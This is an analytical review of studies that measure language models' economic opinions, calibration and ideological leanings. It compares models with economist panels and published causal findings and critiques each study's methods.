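High agreement shows that a model can reproduce what academic economists tend to think. Because the prompt told the model to play an academic economist, it is weaker evidence that the model would give those views without that instruction. The instruction may not matter much, though. *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT* (Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin, 2024) found that telling ChatGPT to answer a survey as a climate-policy expert changed only some of its answers, and those only slightly. But that study covered one chatbot and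 one topic, and Gürdal and Torul did not try a second prompt.

### The missing "strongly agree"

The economists chose "strongly agree" in 13.1% of their responses and the models in 0.1%. Four of the five newest models never chose it. The models could not abstain, so the fairest comparison is the middle column below, which leaves out the 17.9% of responses in which an economist gave no opinion.

| Answer | Economists, all responses | Economists who gave an opinion | Average of the models |
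|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion | 17.9% | – | – |

The models mostly replaced strong agreement with plain agreement, but they also disagreed more and expressed uncertainty about half as often. Avoiding strong agreement lowers their exact-match scores, because a model that never answers "strongly agree" misses whenever that is the panel's most common answer, even if it answers "agree".

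Economists use "strongly agree" for claims that the profession regards as close to settled. If a model gives the same mild "agree" to such a claim and to one that barely has a majority, someone taking its advice can't tell which claim has more support among economists.

### When economists disagree

All the models matched the panel less often on statements that divided it. Their errors were also larger on recent statements, mostly because recent polls asked about more disputed matters, such as supply shocks in the pandemic. When Gürdal and Torul accounted for how widely the economists' votes were spread and how many economists were uncertain, the trend over time shrank by about 74% and was no longer statistically significant. The larger errors are therefore weak evidence that the models' knowledge was out of date.

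Gürdal and Torul conclude that models fail on contested questions because the training text contains no single clear answer to repeat. But part of this failure comes from the scoring. Suppose that, of 100 economists, 35 agree with a statement, 33 are uncertain and 32 disagree. A model that disagrees is scored as two steps away from the correct answer, even though nearly as many economists disagree as agree. An economist chosen at random would also be marked wrong about two times in three. They acknowledge that the score does not distinguish agreeing with the largest group from being correct.

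It is more useful to ask whether a model's answers reflect disagreement among economists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3 chose "uncertain" more often when the panel was more divided. Claude 3 Haiku and Grok 4.1 almost never chose it, however divided the panel was.

Gürdal and Torul used keywords to separate 134 statements about what someone should do from 751 about what is the case. Every model matched the panel less often on the "should" statements, with gaps ranging from 2.7 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku to 15.6 for Grok 3. This isn't necessarily a defect, since evidence alone cannot settle such questions.

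### Confidence that carries little information

The models reported an average confidence of 7.5 out of 10, against 5.8 for the economists. Gürdal and Torul compared the models' confidence with how often their answers matched the panel's. Answers given with a confidence of 8, for example, should match about 80% of the time, so if only 60% matched, the error for that group would be 20 points. The expected calibration error is the average of these errors over all groups, weighted by group size. It ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.2 to 39 for Grok 4.1, whose confidence averaged 84% although only 45% of its answers matched the panel's.

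The economists scored 22 points on this measure, worse than 13 of the 15 models. Gürdal and Torul explain that the models do well on settled questions, which dominate the average. But the comparison is also unfair to the economists, because nobody asked them how likely they were to agree with their colleagues. An economist who is certain that the majority is wrong counts as badly calibrated here, even if she turns out to be right. The most confident economists matched the panel less often than moderately confident ones, which suggests that many of them knew they were in the minority.

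Higher confidence mostly did not mean a more reliable answer. Each model's average confidence was at most 0.57 points higher when it matched the panel than when it did not, and for Claude 3 Haiku the difference was 0.01.

On the third of statements that divided economists most, some models' confidence better predicted whether their answers matched economists' views. Each extra point of confidence raised the chance of a match by about 16 percentage points for Grok 4 and 7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but by less than half a percentage point for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A user can't tell from the confidence score alone how well it predicts a match.

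### Why asking several models is a weak substitute for a panel

A cautious official might put the same question to several chatbots and trust an answer they share. This works if the chatbots make different mistakes. If five chatbots are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 68% of the time. If all five make the same errors, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than a single chatbot.

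The models agree with each other more often than economists do. Gürdal and Torul compared all 105 pairs of models and found that two models gave the same answer to 69.4% of statements. For 3,419 pairs of economists who had answered at least 100 of the same statements, the figure was 39.1%.

Some of that gap comes from how the models use the scale, because respondents who choose "agree" 60% of the time will often match by chance. With the frequencies in the table above, two models answering independently would give the same answer on about 44% of statements, and two economists on about 28%. The models exceed chance by roughly 26 points and the economists by 11, so the gap narrows but remains large. The correlation between votes, which depends less on how often each answer is chosen, is also higher for pairs of models (0.65) than for pairs of economists (0.37).

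Using models from different companies adds little variety of opinion. Two models from the same developer agreed on 70.8% of statements, and two from different developers agreed on 69.2%. DeepSeek is Chinese and the other four companies are American, so training in different countries evidently made little difference to these answers either.

On the most divisive third of statements, pairs of models still agreed 61.0% of the time, compared with 31.2% for pairs of economists. A second opinion is most useful on these statements. If a minister asks five economists about one of them, they will probably disagree, and the minister will learn which assumptions the answer depends on. Five chatbots may well all give the same answer, which could lead the minister to conclude that the matter is settled.

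Different prompts could produce more varied views. GPT-4 judged the price of snow shovels quite differently when Horton and colleagues described it as a socialist or a libertarian. But the user then has to choose which viewpoints to include, whereas real economists already have their own.

### Freshwater and saltwater

A model can be close to the centre of the profession and still lean to one side of it. American economists have long distinguished a market-oriented "freshwater" school, named after the Great Lakes, from a more intervention-oriented "saltwater" school on the coasts. Gürdal and Torul count economists at Chicago and the Hoover Institution as freshwater and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as saltwater. (Hoover is in California, so it belongs with Chicago by outlook and not by geography.)

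They then compared economists who had voted on the same statement. For example, if Claude answered "agree", they checked whether freshwater economists were more likely to have agreed than economists at none of these institutions. The table gives the difference in the chance of a match, in percentage points, for five of the models.

| Model | Freshwater premium | Saltwater premium |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
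| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The freshwater premium was statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models, and Gürdal and Torul call this a "Freshwater Bias". The results don't fully support that name. In this table, saltwater economists mostly get a premium over unaffiliated economists too, so the freshwater premium alone does not show a lean towards markets. The freshwater premium was larger than the saltwater one for only 10 of the 15 models. If each model were independently as likely to favour one school as the other, at least 10 would favour the freshwater school about 15% of the time. The models also answer so much alike that they amount to fewer than 15 independent tests.

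The gaps are also small enough to have explanations other than ideology. An exact match requires the same word, so a school whose members say "agree" where others say "strongly agree" will match the models more often without differing in outlook. The comparison also appears to include abstentions, which no model could match. A group that abstained four percentage points less often than others could gain nearly two points from that alone. Leaving out abstentions and merging "agree" with "strongly agree" would show whether any ideological lean remains.

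The same doubts apply to the study's "Nobel Premium". Thirteen of the 15 models matched Nobel laureates significantly more often than other economists, and the premium ranged from 0.7 to 3.0 points across all 15. Gürdal and Torul suggest that the training text gives extra weight to famous economists. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that laureates abstain less often.

They also report that all 15 models matched the American panel more often than the European one. The two panels had only one statement in common, so the Europeans may simply have received harder questions.

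### Reading a lean from the explanations

Gürdal and Torul also looked for bias in the one or two sentences each model wrote to justify its vote, and found a saltwater bias rather than a freshwater one.

To turn a justification into a number, they first had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write five model justifications for every statement, one for each answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A second program, called an embedding model, converted every text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They could then measure how similar a justification is to each of the five reference texts, and convert the similarities into shares:

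πₖ = exp(sₖ / 0.01) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / 0.01)

Here sₖ is the similarity to reference text k, and πₖ is the justification's share for that answer. Suppose the similarities, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", are 0.60, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 and 0.65. The formula gives "agree" about 70%, "strongly agree" about 26%, and the other three answers little. On a scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree", the average answer is 4.2.

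By this measure, the models favoured strong answers far more than their votes suggested. "Strongly agree" received an average share of 22.3%, against 0.1% of the votes. Gürdal and Torul infer that the models have strong views which their training keeps out of the final answer.

Another possible explanation is that the measure is imprecise. Because the formula divides by 0.01, tiny differences in similarity have large effects. If the last similarity in the example were 0.67 instead of 0.65, "strongly agree" would get 72%. Justifications for agreeing and strongly agreeing with the same view share most of their content, so a difference of 0.02 could easily come from word choice. When Gürdal and Torul turned the justifications back into single answers, these matched the panel's most common answer only 29% to 38% of the time, far less often than the models' actual votes did. Either the models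 routinely contradicted themselves within two sentences or the measure often misclassified their justifications, and the second seems more likely. Running the measure on the comments that panel members leave beside their votes would be a good check.

Gürdal and Torul also examined the models' ideological leanings. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write justifications for all 885 statements in the style of three economists: Daron Acemoglu of MIT, Emmanuel Saez of Berkeley and John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution, the most market-oriented of the three. They then scored these texts in the same way and checked which simulated economist each model most resembled.

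Across all the statements, the models were almost equally distant from Acemoglu (1.10), Saez (1.12) and Cochrane (1.16). The difference was clearer on the 346 statements where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane were at least two steps apart. On these, 14 of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu, and only Grok 4.1 leaned slightly towards Cochrane. DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o leaned most towards Acemoglu, siding with him on about 55% of these statements and with Cochrane on about 30%.

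The weakness is that Claude both wrote the reference texts and simulated the economists. Gürdal and Torul mention that using these reference texts is circular, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 15 models scored. The simulated economists are a further problem. If Claude's imitation of Acemoglu sounds like an ordinary chatbot answer and its imitation of Cochrane sounds like a caricature, every model will score closer to Acemoglu.

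The panel members' real votes provide a check that does not depend on Claude. Gürdal and Torul identified the panel member whose voting record each model most resembled. For eight of the 15 models, this was Raj Chetty of Harvard, a saltwater economist by their definition, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.74. That fits poorly with a freshwater bias, although Chetty may just often vote with the majority. Together, the votes and the justifications support only the conclusion that these models sit near the middle of a panel whose members' outlooks range from Cochrane's to Saez's.

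### What about heterodox economics?

Freshwater and saltwater economists disagree with each other, but both belong to the orthodox mainstream. The panel draws its members from elite departments that teach this mainstream, so a model could dismiss Marxian, post-Keynesian and ecological economics and still get a perfect score for matching the panel's votes.

*Ortho-Heterodox Biases and the Economist Algorithms of ChatGPT* (Iazdi, 2023) is the most direct test of whether a language model leans towards orthodox or heterodox economics, and one of the oldest. Iazdi surveyed academic economists in Brazil, where heterodox schools are established in leading universities and journals. Iazdi expected ChatGPT to sound orthodox because orthodox writing is probably more common in its training text.

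In April 2023 Iazdi asked ChatGPT about Brazil's central interest rate, its income tax and ways to reduce inequality. Economists then rated ChatGPT's three answers and statements by two finance ministers from 0 (extremely orthodox) to 10 (extremely heterodox), without knowing the source of any of them. The usable sample was 83 people, most of whom placed themselves at 8 or above.

| Text | Average rating |
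|---|---|
| Former minister Paulo Guedes | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT on the interest rate | 3.6 |
| ChatGPT on income tax | 4.9 |
| ChatGPT on inequality | 5.7 |
| Minister Fernando Haddad | 6.4 |

The economists could recognize an orthodox text, as their ratings of the ministers show. ChatGPT's three texts averaged 4.8, close to the neutral 5, and Iazdi found no consistent lean.

Raters who described themselves as more heterodox also tended to rate ChatGPT as more heterodox. Among the 67 who clearly told the two ministers apart, each step towards heterodoxy in a rater's description of herself raised her average rating of ChatGPT by 0.17. A fully heterodox economist would therefore rate the same texts about 1.7 points more heterodox than a fully orthodox one. A rater's school explained only about 9% of the variation, but it still matters for the result because the sample was so lopsided. By the same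 estimate, a rater exactly in the middle would have given ChatGPT about 4.7, and a rater at 2 about 4.2.

ChatGPT may also have seemed neutral because it avoided taking a position. When asked whether it would raise or lower the interest rate, it explained when a central bank does either and said that the decision depends on the state of the economy. It did make proposals on inequality, including better schools, higher taxes on dividends and property, and small loans for poor families, but an orthodox economist could support all of these. Iazdi recognizes that three texts from one early chatbot are too few to settle the question. The survey also measured how the texts sounded to economists, not whether they were right.

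Later studies compared models with the wider profession. *Revealed Preferences*, a 2024 working paper from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, examined ChatGPT's opinions on economic issues. Salekpay and colleagues came closer to a heterodox question, because their survey of almost 800 climate-policy researchers included three statements about economic growth. The answers sort people into three positions. Supporters of green growth think an economy can keep growing while it protects the environment. Supporters of degrowth want rich countries to give up growth. Those who favour "agrowth" would stop treating GDP as a goal and accept whatever growth results from good policies.

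Among the researchers, 27% favoured green growth, 28% degrowth and 45% agrowth. ChatGPT neither agreed nor disagreed with any of the statements, but described a "prevailing view" on each. Salekpay and colleagues judged that its first answer fitted green growth, its second degrowth and its third agrowth. Someone who asked only one of the three questions could therefore think ChatGPT had a definite position.

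ChatGPT's ratings of policy instruments were closer to textbook economics than the researchers' were. It rated carbon taxes and tradable emission permits as highly efficient and subsidies for adopting clean technology as inefficient, while the researchers rated those subsidies much higher. Its priorities were less clear than theirs, because it gave the maximum score to effectiveness, efficiency, fairness and political feasibility. Most researchers put effectiveness first, and only 6.5% gave all four the maximum score.

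Few researchers seem to have tested newer models on heterodox economics. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) examines models' environmental attitudes, and *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future* (Bush, Aksoy and colleagues, 2025) compares five models' views on sustainability. Concern for the environment is compatible with both orthodox and ecological economics, so it doesn't show which of the two a model favours. Anthropocene's *How AI narrows our vision of climate solutions* (2025) describes a study in which chatbots tended to suggest cautious, incremental answers to environmental problems. If chatbots generally do this, they would be less likely to suggest proposals such as degrowth, but the reason could be a preference for moderation that has nothing to do with economics.

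*Propaganda is all you need* (2024) offers a Marxian explanation of why language models might lean towards orthodox economics. It argues that models express the dominant ideology because the companies that train them are nearly all run for profit and have a class interest in steering them towards capitalism. The similarity of models from rival companies fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler idea that the companies train on much the same text. The paper doesn't include a test of economic views that could distinguish between the two.

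A useful test would use claims on which a school of economics takes a definite position. Post-Keynesian economists, for instance, stress that banks create new deposits when they lend, whereas many textbooks have described banks as lending out money that savers had deposited. Researchers could first ask a model to explain the post-Keynesian position and have post-Keynesians grade the explanation. They could then ask, without mentioning any school, what happens when a bank makes a loan. A model might fail the first part because its training data included too little post-Keynesian writing, or pass it and still give the textbook answer by default. Giving the textbook answer by default would matter more for planning, since an official who has never heard of post-Keynesian economics will not ask for it.

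A single scale from orthodox to heterodox would be too crude for measuring language models' economic views. One of Iazdi's respondents pointed out that in ecological and environmental economics, the two camps often share the same neoclassical framework. The scale would also place Austrian and Marxian economists together at the heterodox end.

### Well supported, or just often repeated?

A model might answer that rent control reduces the supply of housing because good studies found this, or because the claim appears in countless textbooks and newspaper columns. The answer is the same either way, so agreement with the panel doesn't show which reason applies. The two reasons would lead to different answers when new evidence contradicts a familiar claim, or when a poorly supported claim is very popular.

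Gürdal and Torul tested whether models repeat remembered answers by comparing their errors on statements published before and after their training text ends. A model that relies on memory should suddenly do worse after this cutoff. They tested two models from 2024 that had enough later statements, using polls from the 18 months before and after each model's cutoff. Gemini 1.5 Pro's average error jumped at the cutoff by 0.21 of a step on the five-step scale, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.028). Claude 3 Haiku's error did not change significantly.

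The jump suggests that Gemini 1.5 Pro partly relied on memory, unless the later statements happened to be harder for it. Claude 3 Haiku showed no jump, which rules out memorizing the poll itself but not repeating the profession's usual opinion. Economists had written about tariffs for two centuries before any poll on tariffs, so a model can answer a new statement by repeating old text.

Salekpay and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT gives similar weight to all its training texts and is poor at picking out the relevant ones. When they asked about its sources, it replied that it drew on academic and other publications but could not give the proportions. This reply is poor evidence, because a model has no record of which texts shaped an answer. The experts in the same survey are also an imperfect standard. Salekpay and colleagues thought recent studies supported ChatGPT over the average researcher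 on the efficiency of subsidies and direct regulation.

A more direct test would put evidence into the prompt and vary its quality. Researchers could show a model either a large, careful study that contradicts the usual view of rent control or a small, careless one with the same conclusion. A model that responds to evidence should change its answer more after the careful study. One that repeats common opinion should hardly change its answer after either study, and one that defers to the user should change it about equally after both.

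Even a model that passed would only be reasoning well about what economists have written, and economists can share the same mistakes. Published measurements of the effects of policies, such as the findings collected for *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, provide a standard that depends less on opinion.

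## Are language models equally accurate when markets work and when government works?

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, released in April 2026 and revised that October, tests models on questions with checkable answers, rather than asking for opinions such as whether the minimum wage should rise. Each question describes a place, a time and a policy, and the model has to say which way an outcome moved in a published study.

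The two outlooks can lead to different predictions about a minimum wage increase. A market-oriented economist expects employment to fall because labour costs more. An intervention-oriented economist expects it to hold up, because better-paid workers spend more or because higher wages help firms fill jobs. Studies of particular increases have found both results. If a model predicts the results well when they fit one outlook and badly when they fit the other, it may be relying on that outlook instead of the circumstances in the prompt. A user would find this hard to notice, because "employment held up" sounds like a summary of evidence.

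### How the researchers found contested effects

The findings come from Lee, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *EconCausal*, a dataset built by largely the same group. They started with 5,006 working papers that later appeared in five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. They used GPT-5 mini to list the cause-and-effect pairs reported in each paper, and kept the pairs that turned up in at least two of three readings. Three other models then scored each pair from an empirical paper, and the researchers discarded the 27.3% that scored too low, leaving 10,490 pairs from 2,595 papers.

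Each pair has one of four signs: a significant increase, a significant decrease, no significant effect, or mixed results. Three economics professors checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the pairs in it that had passed the filter. So perhaps one pair in seven has some flaw, though the professors rarely objected to the sign.

To find the contested pairs, the researchers asked four models (a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok) which sign people with each outlook would expect. They gave the models the paper's title and setting but not its result. A majority vote decided the expected sign for each outlook, and a pair counted as contested if the two signs differed, which was true of 1,056 pairs. For example, people with either outlook would expect an oil price shock to raise inflation, but they would disagree about how a corporate tax affects investment.

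Two economics professors reviewed 126 of the classifications and accepted 93.6% and 98.4% of them. This is a weaker check than having them label the pairs themselves, because a plausible label is easy to accept. Some titles also reveal a paper's result, which could have influenced the four models.

The measured sign matched one of the two outlooks in 878 of the contested pairs, with 507 matching the intervention-oriented expectation and 371 the market-oriented one. The other 178 matched neither, for example when the two expectations were a rise and a fall and the study found no significant effect.

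### Two ways to measure a lean

The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the 507 intervention-side pairs minus its accuracy on the 371 market-side pairs. A model that gets 70% of the first group right and 60% of the second has a gap of +10 percentage points.

The directional error score looks only at wrong answers:

score = 100 × (errors towards intervention − errors towards markets) / all errors

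Suppose a model makes 300 errors. It gives the sign that fits the intervention-oriented outlook in 120 of them, the sign that fits the market-oriented outlook in 90, and a sign that fits neither in the other 90. The score is 100 × (120 − 90) / 300, or +10.

### Seventeen of twenty models favour one side

The researchers tested 13 closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and seven open ones, which anyone can download. Developers have since released newer models in most of these model families. The table shows eight of the 20 models and the average for each group.

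| Model | Accuracy, intervention side | Accuracy, market side | Gap (points) | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
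| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Closed models, average | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
| Open models, average | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on the intervention side. Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were more accurate on the market side. The most recent releases generally had smaller gaps than older ones. With this many pairs, chance can easily move a model's gap by six points, so the three market-side gaps could be due to chance. Sixteen models have gaps of more than nine points, which are probably too large to be due to chance. The gaps hardly changed when the researchers reworded the prompt in five ways.

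The average gap was positive in all seven subfields examined, but it was 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and only 1.0 in trade. The small gap in trade fits mainstream economists' long-standing support for free trade. However, only 38 of the contested pairs concern trade. If every model had got one more market-side trade pair right, the trade gap would have shifted by about five points, so the ranking of subfields is uncertain.

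### What a guesser without an ideology would score

These gaps could arise without ideological bias, because 57.7% of the 878 measured signs favour intervention. A guesser who knew only this rate, and randomly gave the intervention-oriented sign 57.7% of the time, would on average be right on 57.7% of the intervention-side pairs and 42.3% of the market-side pairs. That difference of about 15 points is larger than the average gap in either group.

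Real models also get some signs right without guessing, which shrinks the gap. A model that did this for 37% of the signs and guessed the rest at the same rate would get about 73.4% right on the intervention side and 63.6% on the market side, close to the closed models' 72.5% and 64.1%. At 18%, it would get 65.3% and 52.7%, close to the open models' 66.1% and 51.9%.

The shares of 37% and 18% reproduce each group's overall accuracy, so only the gap tests this explanation. It predicts gaps of 9.7 and 12.6 points, and the actual gaps are 8.5 and 14.2. The calculation is rough because it ignores answers of "mixed" and "no effect", but it leaves little of the average gap for ideology to explain. The researchers similarly report that when the models gave one of the two contested signs, they gave the intervention-oriented one 59.5% of the time, close to the 57.7% in the data.

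The error score is less open to this objection than the accuracy gap. On the 878 pairs, the guesser makes about 214 errors in each direction (57.7% of 371 and 42.3% of 507), so its score is zero. The closed models' average score of +2.3 means about six more errors towards intervention than towards markets in 878 answers. For the open models, the difference is about 26 errors.

Even a high error score does not prove ideology. The intervention-oriented sign is correct more often, so a guesser trying to be right as often as possible would give it every time. Every error would then lean towards intervention, for a score of +100.

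### What the controls settle

The researchers also considered whether the market-side findings are harder to predict. They had GPT-5 mini rate the difficulty of each pair from 1 to 5, then matched pairs from the two sides that had the same subfield and difficulty. This left 352 pairs on each side. The average gap over all 20 models fell only from 10.5 to 9.5 points, and the same 17 models did better on the intervention side.

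The difficulty ratings are imperfect because GPT-5 mini was given the correct sign when it rated each result. If market-side results were surprising to it, it may have rated them as harder, and matching on difficulty would then have hidden part of a real lean. The small drop is therefore stronger evidence that difficulty does not explain the gap.

But matching does not answer the base-rate objection, because it balances the questions without changing how often a guesser picks each sign. A guesser who still gives the intervention-oriented sign 57.7% of the time will still show a gap of about 15 points on the matched pairs. Their error score will rise from zero to about +15, because matching removed 155 intervention-side pairs and only 19 market-side ones, which eliminated many of the errors towards markets. Consistent with this arithmetic, the number of models with a positive error score rose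 from 15 to 18 after matching.

A regression on all 878 pairs has the same limitation. The odds of a correct answer were about 59% higher on the intervention side before any adjustment, and about 50% higher after the researchers adjusted for model, subfield, difficulty and measured sign. The guesser's odds would be about 86% higher on that side.

Adjusting for the sign of the findings reduced the intervention-side advantage by only about a tenth, so the models' greater accuracy on increases than on decreases explains little of it. On the economics questions in the wider dataset, Lee and colleagues found average accuracies of 80% for increases and 66% for decreases. That gap could look like an ideological lean if intervention-side findings were more often increases.

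### Leans in particular models

The base rate explains the averages much better than it explains the results of some individual models. Given their overall accuracy, Qwen3 8B should have a gap of about 11 points and Claude Opus 4.6 one of about 9, but their actual gaps are 20.3 and −3.3. The errors of Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast also lean towards markets. Compared with the published findings, Qwen3 8B's predictions seem too favourable to government and Opus 4.6's too favourable to markets.

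Particular models may well lean ideologically, but not all in the same direction. This makes it hard to describe language models in general as either intervention-oriented or having the "freshwater" bias that Gürdal and Torul reported.

Models' memory of the source papers complicates the comparison between older and newer models. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues gave models the setting, cause and outcome of 68 findings and asked them to name the source paper. Gemini 3 Flash correctly gave the title, an author and the journal for 58.8% of them, Claude Opus 4.6 for 26.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 22.1%. Of the 17 models that appear in both studies, these three had the best recall and were the only ones without an intervention-side advantage.

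A model that remembers a result doesn't have to predict it, so good recall could shrink the gap without changing the model's economic leanings. But recall could not make the remaining errors lean towards markets. Lee and colleagues also found no reliable link between recognizing a paper and predicting its result correctly. The overlap may be a coincidence, though a model can learn a finding without recognizing the paper it came from.

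### Studies that found no effect

The models' difficulty in predicting null and mixed results is a larger weakness than the gap between the two outlooks. On the economics questions in the wider dataset, they correctly predicted the results of only 18% of the studies that found no significant effect and 14% of those with mixed results.

This helps explain why the models do worse on contested findings. The closed models got 60.8% of all 1,056 contested pairs right, against 74.5% of the uncontested ones. They got about 69% right on the 878 contested pairs that fit one of the outlooks. The published averages imply that they got only about 21% right on the other 178, which are probably mostly null and mixed results. This weakness could matter more than ideology to an official deciding whether to fund a programme, because a model that nearly always predicts an effect will rarely identify programmes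 that may do nothing.

Showing a model a related study does not reliably make it more accurate. In another test, Lee and colleagues gave models a finding from one setting and asked about a comparable finding in another. For instance, they told the models that higher subsidies raised insurance take-up in a Chinese field experiment, then asked about an American insurance exchange. In the 124 cases where the two studies had different signs, accuracy averaged 44.3%, compared with 55.8% when the models saw no related study. The models tended to apply the first result to the second setting.

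Economists may find these questions hard too. Three economists answered ten questions from each task. They did worse than the closed models at predicting a sign from a description, but better when a related study had a different sign. With so few people and questions, this is only weak evidence of how economists and models compare.

### Is the published record itself tilted?

In all these scores, the published result counts as the right answer. But *Science under Threat?* (2026) cites research showing that significant findings are more likely to be published, which can tempt researchers to adjust an analysis until it produces one. A dataset drawn from leading journals will therefore contain too few null results, and a model trained on the same literature will learn to predict effects.

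Selective publication could also produce the 57.7% figure. If researchers obtained 100 results that favoured intervention and 100 that favoured markets, and journals published 60 of the first and 44 of the second, the published record would favour intervention 57.7% of the time even though the evidence was evenly split. A model that matched this record would look unbiased on the error score but would still favour intervention too often. If journals preferred results that favoured markets instead, the true share would be above 57.7%.

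Some evidence links economists' politics to their estimates. In *Political Language in Economics*, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024) predicted economists' partisanship from phrases in their articles and compared it with the estimates they published. One of these was the elasticity that helps determine the best top tax rate in Saez's formula. According to the abstract (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2024), moving from the most left-wing author's estimate to the most right-wing author's lowers the best rate from 84% to 58%. Part of this link could be circular, since economists who find that taxes do great harm will probably write about them in different words.

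An experiment with shared data avoids that problem, but its result is in dispute. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, studied 71 teams that used the same data to ask whether immigration affects public support for social programmes. Teams that favoured immigration reported more positive effects than teams that opposed it. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reply that the association depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted it.

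Neither study shows whether the 878 findings lean to one side. The bias researchers acknowledge that publication may have skewed their data and that the pattern need not reflect ideological preference alone.

### Testing on results that are still unknown

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, avoided the problem of memory by using studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. She gave the models the plans that researchers had registered for these studies and asked how large the effects would be. GPT-6 Astra, the newest model tested, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its average squared error was 47% lower than if it had always forecast no effect, and 39% lower than that of a forecast based on the average effect in the other papers.

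The models also gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, and for five of the six models, the ranges contained 75% to 83% of the results. Such forecasts could test ideological bias better, because they show how sure a model is. Suppose a model gives the intervention-oriented sign a 70% chance on each of 100 new questions. If about 70 of the results have that sign, the model is using the evidence well, however often it predicts that sign. If only 50 do, it overestimates how often results favor intervention.

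Registered studies still cover only part of economic policy. Nearly all the studies that Vivalt collected were randomized experiments, which can test a school programme or a cash grant but seldom a tariff or a national minimum wage.

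## Which economic outcomes do language models give most weight?

Researchers can measure how much weight a language model gives each result of a policy, such as more jobs or higher prices, by supplying the forecast themselves and asking the model only for its verdict on the policy. Tests like Vivalt's instead measure what the model expects a policy to do.

### Scoring a policy from its forecast

In *Left Leaning Models*, Chupilkin (2025), who works in the chief economist's office of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, tested which outcomes GPT-4o mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, gives most weight. In each scenario, the model plays a minister or central bank governor deciding whether to adopt a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate change, a trade liberalization, a tax reform or a regulatory reform. The scenario includes staff economists' forecasts of seven outcomes over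 the next two years. The model replies with only a number, from 0 ("definitely reject") to 100 ("definitely adopt").

Each outcome has a higher and a lower version, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible forecasts for each policy and 640 scenarios in all. Chupilkin ran every scenario 100 times, which produced 64,000 scores.

Political scientists call this a conjoint experiment. It isolates the weight of one outcome because it covers every combination. For each forecast with high unemployment, there is another with low unemployment and the same values for the other six outcomes, so those six cancel out when the average scores are compared. GPT-4o mini gave an average score of 53 when unemployment was high and 69 when it was low, so high unemployment lowered the score by 16 points on average.

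| Outcome | Forecasts compared | Effect of the higher version on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | A lower or a higher rate | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution fall or rise | −14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient falls or rises by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial instability | Banks stay stable or stress becomes likelier | −12.7 |
| Public debt | Below 60% of GDP or 90% | −9.0 |
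| Inflation | Near 2% or 5% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 0.5 or 2 points above the baseline forecast | +2.9 |

(The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has everything.)

Adding these effects to the overall average score of 61.4 predicts 99.6 for the best possible forecast and 23.2 for the worst, close to GPT-4o mini's actual averages of 99.3 and 25.9. The model's weights also changed sensibly with the role it was given. High inflation lowered a policy's score by 12.9 points when the model played the head of a central bank, but by only 5 to 6 points when it played a minister.

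### How large is each step?

Chupilkin concludes that language models lean left on economic policy, because they give more weight to jobs, equality and the environment than to growth, inflation and debt. But the table compares changes of very different sizes. The two growth forecasts differ by 1.5 percentage points and the two inflation forecasts by 3. Each percentage point of growth raises the score by 2.0 points, and each percentage point of inflation lowers it by 2.4, so GPT-4o mini gives them about equal weight. If the growth forecasts had differed by 8 percentage points, growth might have ranked near the top.

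The two inequality forecasts differ by 4 Gini points, a large change that usually takes a country many years. GPT-4o mini deducted about 3.6 points for each additional Gini point, the same as for roughly 1.5 percentage points of extra inflation. Whether this trade-off is left-wing depends on what other people would accept. The environmental and financial forecasts contain no numbers, so similar trade-offs cannot be calculated for them.

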